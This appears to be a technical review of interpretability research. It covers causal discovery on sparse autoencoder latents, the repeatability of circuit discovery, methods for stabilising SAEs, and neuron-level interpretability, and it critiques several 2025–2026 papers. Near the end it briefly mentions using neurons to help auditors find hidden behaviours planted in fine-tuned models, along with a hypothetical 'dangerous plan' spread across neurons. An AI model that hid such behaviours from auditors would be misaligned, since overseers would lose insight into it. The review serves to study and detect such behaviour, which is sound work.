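Most methods also assume no hidden common causes, meaning that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. If one does, the search may wrongly draw an arrow between those two. GES and many others also assume faithfulness, which means that two variables look unrelated only if the graph implies it. Faithfulness fails if, for example, $X$ raises $Z$ directly but lowers it by the same amount through $Y$, so that $X$ and $Z$ look unrelated.

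Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, tested 12 methods on artificial data that violated such assumptions. The table shows the average number of arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to correct a method's result, for ten variables and 2,000 samples. The researchers counted a link without a direction as correct if the link existed.

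| Data | DAGMA | GES | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 1.2 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.4 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Measurement error | 12.6 | 20.2 | 25.9 |
| Every variable rescaled to a variance of 1 | 17.9 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Nonlinear relations | 19.0 | 16.2 | 28.3 |

The true graphs probably had about 20 arrows, in which case an empty graph would have about 20 errors. On rescaled or nonlinear data, the linear version of DAGMA made almost as many. Yi and colleagues call continuous methods robust to everything except rescaling because these methods usually did at least as well as the alternatives. But a method can do better than GES and still produce an inaccurate graph. Yi and colleagues also chose the best settings for each dataset, which isn't possible when the true graph is unknown.

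Better search wouldn't necessarily help. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for search by using only five variables and scoring every possible DAG. They generated 90 datasets with small random neural networks, then trained separate networks of the same kind to predict each variable from every possible set of parents. With 80 samples, the best-scoring graph was in the correct equivalence class for 6 of the 90 datasets. This rose to 34 with 2,500 samples, but only to 35 with 8,000. When they examined ten of the 8,000-sample datasets more closely, up to 11 wrong graphs scored significantly better than the true one.

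Olko and colleagues trace these failures to relations that are real but too weak to detect. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but near-cancellation is common and becomes more common as graphs grow. Even for sparse graphs of six variables, every real relation had a correlation above 0.03, whichever variables were controlled for, in only about half of the random datasets, and above 0.1 in only about 20%. Four published neural methods also did not consistently improve on ten-variable graphs as the number of samples increased from 20 to 8,000.

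### Why latents from one layer are a hard case

An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in parallel from one activation, so no latent is an input to another in the same layer. If two of them are related, the reason must be the text, the earlier computation that produced the activation, or a quirk of the SAE, such as overlapping directions. Relationships between latents in the same layer therefore usually have hidden common causes.

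Suppose three latents are connected only through some property of the text that has no latent of its own, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with that property. Any two of the latents then have a correlation of 0.64, which falls to 0.39 after accounting for the third. With 300 examples, that is easily enough to justify all three links under BIC, although no latent influences another. Ten such latents could produce 45 false links.

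SAEs can also violate faithfulness. If an SAE has two nearly identical latents for one feature, each looks irrelevant to everything else once the other's value is known. The search may then connect the wrong latent, or choose different ones on different datasets.

This kind of graph may still predict which latents will be active together. But its arrows can't represent steps in the model's computation, because those steps run from earlier layers to later ones.

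### Causal Concept Graphs

A recent search for such a graph in a language model shows how easily a score can appear to confirm it. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) used 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions. They ran each example through GPT-2 Medium and averaged the layer 12 activations over all its tokens. They then trained a TopK SAE with 256 latents, 13 active per example, and fitted a DAG to the 64 latents that were active most often. They describe their method as DAGMA-style, but it uses the NOTEARS constraint.

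Averaging over tokens gives one set of latent values per example, all from the same layer. The data therefore don't include the order in which features became active, so the graph can't show the sequence of steps in the model's reasoning.

The fitted graphs had 226 to 260 arrows. To test them, Meherab and colleagues compared the effects of the 20 latents with the most outgoing arrows to those of 20 random latents. The average ratio between the two, which they call the Causal Fidelity Score, was 5.65, compared with 1.03 for a random choice of latents. They took this as evidence that the graph identifies causally influential latents.

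The equations don't support that conclusion. Let $c_{ni}$ be the value of latent $i$ on example $n$. The fitted model predicts latent $j$ as $\sum_i c_{ni}W_{ij}$. The "intervention" sets $c_{ni}$ to zero in this sum, which changes the prediction by $c_{ni}W_{ij}$. If $D_i$ is the set of latents that $i$ points to with a weight above 0.01, the effect of latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\sum_n c_{ni}W_{ij}=\left(\sum_n c_{ni}\right)\times\left(\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}W_{ij}\right)$$

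This score is the latent's total activity multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. Nobody changed an activation and ran the rest of the model, so the score would be the same even if the 64 latents had no effect on the rest of GPT-2. It describes the fitted graph and can't confirm that the arrows are causal.

A high score is also easy to get. A random latent with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero. The method replaces this with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, then caps the ratio at 10. Meherab and colleagues say that many ratios reached the cap for this reason, and treat 5.65 as a lower bound on the true advantage. But if half of the random latents had no outgoing arrows, and the chosen latents were otherwise no stronger than random ones, the score would be about 5.5. The random baseline is also hard to interpret because its mean is 1.032, with the same standard deviation,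 for all three datasets, although each dataset has its own graph.

The small amount of data is another concern. A DAG on 64 latents has 4,032 possible arrows. Even if these latents accounted for all the SAE's activity, each would be active on only about 61 of the 300 examples on average. The same examples were used for training and evaluation. Prompts from one dataset, LogiQA, were recorded as nearly zero words long because the dataset stores its text in separate fields. If GPT-2 actually received almost empty prompts, LogiQA's score, the highest of the three, came from data with hardly any reasoning in it.

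Meherab and colleagues describe the graphs as stable across five seeds, but they report only how much the score varied and don't compare the arrows. Two graphs could have the same score and no arrows in common. To test repeatability, they would have to match the latents between seeds, count the shared arrows and compare that count with chance, which is about 13 for two random graphs with 226 arrows each.

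Setting a latent to zero in GPT-2 itself would be a better test, but researchers would have to measure the effects in later layers. If they removed the latent's contribution from the activation and reapplied the same SAE, other latents would change wherever their encoder weights overlap with the removed direction, and those changes would reflect the SAE rather than the model.

### Methods that come with guarantees

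Other research tries to identify hidden causes. It assumes that a few unobserved factors produce the measured variables, and studies when the data determine how many factors there are and what each one affects.

*Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (Kim and Zhou, 2026) links every pair of measured variables whose statistical dependence exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is right, two variables are linked exactly when some factor affects both. The variables affected by one factor then form a clique, a set in which every pair is linked. For example, if one factor affects variables 1, 2 and 3 and another affects 3, 4 and 5, the links form two triangles that share variable 3.

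The proof requires each factor to have at least one variable that no other factor affects. If the second factor affected only variables 2 and 3, its clique would be contained in the first factor's clique. As the amount of data grows, the method finds the number of factors and which variables each one affects, provided this condition holds and a suitable threshold exists.

In practice, nobody knows the right threshold, so Kim and Zhou tried 50 values, fitted a neural network to each resulting structure, and kept the structure that best predicted held-out data. They tested this on artificial data with three or four factors, five variables per factor and 5,000 samples. When they used the true structure to choose the best candidate, the claimed effects had an average F1 score of 0.988 to 0.994. When they chose by performance on the held-out data instead, the average fell to between 0.952 and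 0.964, and the number of wrong entries rose from less than 0.5 to between 1.4 and 2.1.

So the right structure was usually among the candidates, but the selection step sometimes missed it. This made only a small difference in these tests, but Kim and Zhou's larger tests, with up to 100 factors, selected candidates only in a way that requires knowing the true structure. Even with that advantage, the method found only about 60% of the factors when 40% had no variable of their own. It also doesn't recover arrows between factors.

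Zhang and colleagues recover such arrows for factors that are either on or off. Their method first estimates how often each combination of factors occurs and which measured variables each factor affects. It then draws artificial samples from this estimate and runs GES on them, with a score that closely approximates BIC for large samples. They proved that the method finds the correct equivalence class as the data grow if, among other conditions, no factor's effects are a subset of another's and the number of factors is known in advance.

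The estimated graphs had an average of 0.12 errors among 57 arrows on artificial data with ten factors in a chain, continuous measurements and 7,000 samples. With 13 factors and on-off measurements, they had about 14 errors among 81 arrows. The method also recovered the correct graph behind 10,000 artificial images of balls on a seesaw. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the response times of 620 students on a mathematics test as well.

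Neither team ran its method on the activations of a trained model, and such activations do not meet the conditions for the methods' guarantees. Kim and Zhou assume fewer factors than measured variables, but a model in superposition represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem requires at least $2K+1$ measured variables for $K$ factors, so the 2,304 coordinates of a Gemma-2-2B activation would allow at most 1,151 factors. Both methods also need each factor to affect only some of the variables. A typical feature direction has a component along nearly every coordinate, so all the coordinates would merge into one clique.

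### Graphs found by intervention

Researchers can intervene on any part of a neural network, so they don't have to infer causes from observation. The order of the layers also gives the directions of the arrows in the causal graph, which removes the problem of Markov equivalence.

One common intervention uses pairs of prompts, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Researchers run the model on the first prompt but give one component or connection the value it has on the second. They then measure how much the model's preference for a singular verb changes. The connections with the largest average effects over many pairs form a circuit.

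In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues applied this idea to SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They connected latents across a language model's layers and estimated the effects from gradients, because testing every latent separately would take too long. Unlike the score for Causal Concept Graphs, these estimates depend on what the model does with each latent.

Gradients can give the wrong estimate of an activation's effect when the network isn't linear. Suppose the output is zero until an activation $a$ exceeds 1 and then rises by one unit for each unit of $a$. If $a$ falls from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at $a=2$ predicts a fall of 2. EAP-IG, a widely used method, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. In this example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the predicted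 fall is 1, which is correct.

### Would another dataset give the same circuit?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how repeatable such circuits are, using GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. They had earlier found thousands of valid explanations in tiny networks by exhaustive search. The circuits in the 2026 study consist of connections between the models' own components, not SAE latents, so disagreement between SAEs doesn't affect the results. It would also be a problem for circuits built from latents.

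In GPT-2, the exact effect of a typical connection, calculated without gradients, varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. When effects were approximated with gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

They then ran the whole search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, made by drawing examples at random with replacement. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

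| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Share of inputs on which the circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections. The rows aren't fully comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

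Averaging over many inputs should remove much of the noise. If the standard deviation of a connection's effect equals its mean, averaging over 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The connections that appear in some circuits but not others are therefore probably those with effects close to the cut-off, a possibility Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Circuits that overlap only partly could still share a stable core, but the Jaccard index would not reveal it because it counts strong and weak connections equally.

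The choice of settings had a larger effect than the choice of data. On a task about comparing years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave a circuit of 28. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, meaning they shared three connections. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better by this measure.

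Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also point out that a unique circuit may exist even when the results are unstable, because noise in the estimates could also cause instability.

### Which kinds of variation can be fixed?

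Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of three kinds of variation. The first is the change in a circuit when researchers resample the data, and their proposed fix is a more accurate score. EAP-IG divides the path between two prompts into $K$ steps and gives the gradient at each step the same weight, even if the activation moves much further in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves:

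$$\text{EAP-IG: }\ \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\qquad\quad \text{CEAP: }\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Here $M$ is the measured output, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays at 1 in the second. If the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, the output rises by 1. EAP-IG gives 0.5 and CEAP gives 1.

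Wu and colleagues proved that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger score to the branch with the larger effect, while EAP-IG may not. They also compared the circuits each method found from four samples of 1,000 examples, on four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits still varied between samples, but they overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The two methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

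The second kind is variation in how well one circuit works on different inputs. Wu and colleagues consider this largely harmless because it comes from how researchers measure the error. The usual measure divides the gap between the circuit's response and the full model's response by the size of the full model's response. If the model's response is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, the error is 0.2. If the model's response is 0.005 and the circuit's is 0.105, the gap is still 0.1 but the error is 20. For one input, the error rose from 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections to about 80 when Wu and colleagues added more.

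The third kind, variation between phrasings, is harder to fix. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs in GPT-2, all for the task of matching a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The models they examined also used different circuits for different templates on the other two tasks. Méloux and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which seems to conflict with these results, but their figure doesn't include the verb task and compares circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

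Training models to have mostly zero weights didn't clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have reused the same components for unrelated purposes.

If each template has its own circuit, a graph averaged over a mixture of templates may not describe any of them. More data from the same templates would make the graph more repeatable but wouldn't show how the model handles a new template. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another, and the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

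## What makes the results more repeatable, and at what cost?

A circuit may differ between sentence templates because the model handles them differently, and methods should preserve that difference. Differences between seeds can't be explained this way, because both runs use the same model and data. Most attempts to reduce them restrict which dictionaries an SAE can learn. Others merge several runs or give the search extra information.

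### Restricting the dictionary

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced for image models in 2025, tie every latent's direction to the data. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, each direction must lie in the convex hull of the data, which means it is a weighted average of data points $c_i$:

$$d_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,c_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_{ji}=1$$

Fel and colleagues found that directions from different runs agreed more when the runs were restricted to a smaller set of dictionaries. This restriction seems harder to apply to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

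The restriction also allows averages of data points, so a latent that mixes two features satisfies it just as well as one that matches either feature. For example, the average of two equally long data points at 0° and 60° lies at 30°.

A simpler approach is to penalise large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\right)$$

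Because training also holds each decoder direction at length 1, the penalty in practice affects only the encoder. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of latents passed Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. With the penalty, about 35% of the surviving latents passed.

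With the penalty, about 90% of the latents died, and the percentage shared counts only those that survived. At $k=40$, only 1,699 survived. About 35% of them, or roughly 600, were shared, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared latents rose far less than the percentage.

The share of latents with a match was also unusually low to begin with. By decoder similarity alone, the weight penalty raised it from under 10% to about 50%. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable on nearly the same model at $k=64$ without a weight penalty, although their SAEs had half as many latents. The penalty may therefore have partly made up for a training setup that gave poor agreement.

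The effect on steering is similarly uncertain. The researchers added latents' directions to the model's activations and had a language model judge whether the output moved towards each latent's description. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with regularisation, but the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 regularised latents because they had no valid description. If those count as failures, the rate is 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance.

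The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller dictionary. Comparing the regularised SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents would test this, but they did not do so.

Cross-sample consistency regularisation aims for consistency between inputs rather than between seeds. It penalises latents with similar directions for being active together, so that each concept keeps the same latent across the inputs in a batch. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, report less feature splitting and absorption on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Fewer redundant latents might also help two runs agree, since Song and colleagues attributed some of the disagreement between runs to spare latents, but only a comparison across seeds could show that.

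The tradeoff is clearer with HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several sparsity levels at once. Gerasimov and colleagues found that on GPT-2 this raised the share of stable latents from 52% to 72% but lowered explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876.

They also tried changing how the loss measures error. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, so different runs can treat those directions differently without much effect on the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced it with

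$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary squared error. At $\alpha=1$, an error in a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts about 100 times as much. Larger values of $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially.

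### Redesigning the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, each aimed at a reason why its solution may not be unique:

1. They let latents take negative values and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value. One latent can then represent a direction and its opposite.
2. They penalised overlap between latents that compete to explain the same input.
3. They replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps.

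For the second change, they take the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest values before the cut-off. This includes the active latents and the ones that came closest to being active. When every direction has length 1, their measure of overlap equals

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\ne j}}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle^2$$

For two latents with a similarity of 0.6, $R$ is 0.36, and for perpendicular latents it is zero. The penalty does not apply to overlap between latents that never compete, so it is much less strict than a rule that applies to every pair in the dictionary.

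The table shows the results for SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of which are active at a time. The last column is estimated from the average overlap between runs after matching.

| Version | Squared error | Decoder similarity between runs | Active latents that two runs share, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
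| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |

Allowing negative values improved repeatability the most, but it raised squared error by about 7%. Sparse probing results hardly changed. The score for removing spurious correlations fell from 0.38 to 0.33, but that score is a poor measure of quality. On the image model DINOv2, allowing negative values had almost no effect on which latents were active, and the overlap penalty helped more.

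On real activations, the five-step encoder had the lowest error but the worst agreement between runs. On artificial data, it had almost no error and its runs agreed closely, with a decoder similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.61 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues infer that the remaining obstacle on real activations is optimisation (training doesn't reliably reach the same solution) rather than the encoder's flexibility.

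The artificial data may also have favoured the redesign. The features' true strengths were negative as often as positive, so a standard TopK SAE needed two latents for each feature but had only 4,096 latents for 4,096 features. If real features are mostly present or absent rather than positive or negative, allowing negative values should help less. Allowing them cut the error by about 30% on artificial data but increased it on Pythia-160M.

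### Combining several runs

Researchers can also keep the SAE design unchanged and combine several trained SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) did this in two ways. In bagging, they trained SAEs independently from different starting weights and used them together. In boosting, they trained each new SAE to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed.

Putting many dictionaries together raises some measures of agreement automatically. If a latent reappears in a share $p$ of independent runs, the chance that it has a match somewhere in an ensemble of $n$ runs is

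$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A latent that reappears in half of all runs has a 99.6% chance of a match in an ensemble of eight SAEs, and one that reappears in only 5% of runs still has a 34% chance. Nearest-neighbour matching would therefore show much better agreement even though no individual run had improved. The drawback is a dictionary eight times as large, with many near-copies. If each SAE activates 64 latents per token, the ensemble activates 512.

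Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this growth by selecting from the pooled latents:

1. They train several SAEs with different seeds and pool their decoder directions.
2. They go through the pool and discard any direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one they have already kept.
3. They count how often each remaining direction appears across the runs.
4. They build a new SAE of the original size from the most frequent directions and train it on about 2 million tokens.

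This SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least frequent directions did worse than one trained from random weights for the same time, so the choice of directions matters.

The pooled SAE also did about as well on the usual scores. Interpretability rose from 0.82 to 0.85 and single-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.67, while SCR fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and TPP from 0.11 to 0.09. Only the interpretability gain is larger than the scoring noise Chanin measured, though on a different SAE. That gain is unsurprising because stable latents already had higher interpretability scores.

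The main drawback is the extra computing power required. Training ten source SAEs on a billion tokens each takes 10 billion tokens in total. That seems a better use of the tokens than one long run, since a single SAE trained on 10 billion tokens still had about 8% unstable latents, while SAEs built from modest pools had mostly stable ones.

With very few runs, however, luck affects the selection. Suppose there are four runs, and a latent found in one of them would appear in half of all runs over the long term. It still has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three of the others. The new SAE will include some of these lucky latents, so it will look more stable than it is. Building two SAEs from separate pools of runs and comparing them would avoid this.

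The short final training stage also undid some of the gain. Before it, every selected latent had reappeared in at least about 30% of runs, but afterward some latents had moved to directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions help reconstruction and aren't just random artefacts. They caution that their result depends on combining runs, and that they haven't shown a single run could be as stable without losing accuracy.

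### Learning from differences between inputs

More information about the inputs can make a unique solution possible. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train on the difference between the activations of two texts. Suppose each text activates 50 features, and 47 of these are active in both at the same strengths. Each activation is a sum of 50 directions, but the difference involves only six, three from each text, because the shared features cancel.

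Let $V$ be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair of texts, and let $A_V$ contain their directions. For two activations $x$ and $\tilde x$ with concept strengths $c$ and $\tilde c$,

$$\tilde x-x=A_V(\tilde c_V-c_V)$$

The model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts in $V$ don't outnumber the dimensions and have linearly independent directions. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences with as few changed concepts as possible, without labels for which concepts changed.

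Joshi and colleagues proved that this recovers the directions, up to order and scale, under several further conditions. The number of latents must equal the number of changing concepts, and the sparsity limit must match the average number of changes. The pairs must also vary enough that no two concepts always change together. For example, if every pair that changes from English to French also changes from formal to informal, the method can't separate language from formality.

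They tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are a form of MCC that compares latents with known concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
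| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage is large for correlated concepts, where an ordinary SAE is most likely to mix them. It is small on most of the realistic datasets, and the result for biographies varied by ±0.21. The method learned a direction that changes English to French in words about occupations, and this direction also worked on words for household objects. Directions from ordinary SAEs did no better on the household objects than simple baselines.

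These scores measure how well the results match human labels rather than whether separate runs agree, so they don't show how repeatable the method is. The theory gives a reason to expect runs to agree when its conditions hold, but researchers rarely know how many concepts change in ordinary text. When Joshi and colleagues used more latents than changing concepts, steering became more accurate but the match with the labels dropped substantially. The method also can't find a concept that never changes within a pair.

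### When the method imposes the agreement

A constraint can raise agreement by imposing the same arbitrary choice on every run. In the earlier calculation, two latents that each have a similarity of 0.7 to the true feature agree at only 0.49 if their errors are unrelated. If a constraint gives the errors a similarity of 0.6, the agreement becomes

$$0.49+0.51\times 0.6\approx 0.80$$

Agreement has risen by more than half, but each latent is as far from the feature as before.

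If researchers gave every run the same random decoder and never trained it, the PW-MCC would be exactly 1, even though the decoder had learned nothing. Researchers might not detect this from probing scores, since Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders scored close to trained SAEs.

Some methods explicitly train SAEs to agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. This may improve the dictionaries if real features are the easiest ones for all the SAEs to share. But because training rewarded agreement among those SAEs, their agreement is not independent evidence that the features are real.

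One way to check whether a constraint is itself producing the agreement is to repeat the procedure on data with nothing to find, such as noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and see whether agreement stays high. Ordinary SAEs passed a similar test on Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2, and running the test on each of the constrained designs would be informative too.

Researchers should also vary any arbitrary choice in the constraint. For an archetypal SAE, they could draw new data points for each run. If the dictionaries then differ again, the original runs matched because they shared the same points.

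Neither check measures correctness directly. Measuring it requires artificial data with known features, or another test that doesn't reward agreement. Even in their tests on artificial data, Nelson and colleagues compare the runs with one another, not with the true directions. The five-step SAEs probably found those directions, because their reconstruction is almost perfect, but GT-MCC would test this directly.

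### Reading the neurons instead

Researchers can also drop the learned dictionary and study the network's own neurons. These are fixed once training ends, so everyone who lists them gets the same list. Principal component analysis is also perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone doesn't favor neurons over it. The better argument for neurons is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes them units of its actual computation.

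Researchers moved away from studying individual neurons because so many seemed to combine unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes most of this to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination looks arbitrary if you see only the end of training. If most mixed neurons developed this way, researchers don't need a second network to separate their meanings.

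The evidence for language models comes partly from the preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B behind the 90% estimate. Cammarata estimates that another 7% or so of the neuron poles have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are still unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million such neurons with two poles each, so the unexplained share is still about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Cammarata notes that the 90% figure changes with how weak an activation auditors consider and what they count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor could count that as one thing with offshoots or as several things. Among strong activations in a few small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

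Neel Nanda objects to this flexibility. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. A vague enough label can cover almost any collection of inputs, so a label has to predict what a neuron will ignore as well as what will activate it. The "pointed shapes" label for the cat-and-car neuron does this to some extent. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

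Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They evaluate descriptions partly by using them to simulate a neuron's activity and to create new inputs. They also compare neurons with random directions, which guards against labels that would seem to fit almost anything.

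To measure sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 320 of the 4,096 available neurons (7.8%) were enough to keep the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Explaining one prediction in a larger model may therefore involve many more neurons.

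Anthropic's work from November studies neurons through their outputs. Whenever a neuron in an MLP block is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what these vectors contribute and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

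In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, so a fact may not have a neuron of its own even when individual neurons are easy to interpret. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

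Neurons were also useful without a newly trained dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These tests show that some neurons are useful, but not that a full set of neuron labels would explain the model.

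Even a complete set of MLP neuron labels would cover only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition among MLP neurons because interference would add too much noise, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Many of the SAEs in this literature analyse the residual stream, which has no neurons, so a method for separating its directions is still needed even if MLP neurons are readable.

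### Labelling neurons is also a search

The same neurons can be labelled differently from one audit to the next. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and the network didn't change between the two audits, so almost all of the increase comes from different tools and a different standard. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because it also involves a different model.

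Tools can introduce errors that look like properties of the neuron. In Cammarata's audit, the *Titanic* neuron appeared to have unrelated functions partly because it often fired just before the word "boat". The tool's interpretation of each activation was based only on the preceding text, which excluded that word. Shone and Dunlap also cite earlier evidence that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset researchers use to find its strongest activations.

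Researchers could measure this variation as they do for SAEs. They could have two automated labellers describe the same neurons using different text, then test whether the two descriptions predict the same activations on new inputs. Comparing the wording wouldn't be enough, because "pointed shapes" and "cat faces and car fronts" might predict similar activations on one dataset and very different ones on another. The test would also need random directions or a randomised network as a baseline, since descriptions can score well even when a network has learned nothing.

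Even good labels for single neurons wouldn't explain what the neurons do in combination. In an example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks, so neither label would reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so researchers can't check every combination one by one.
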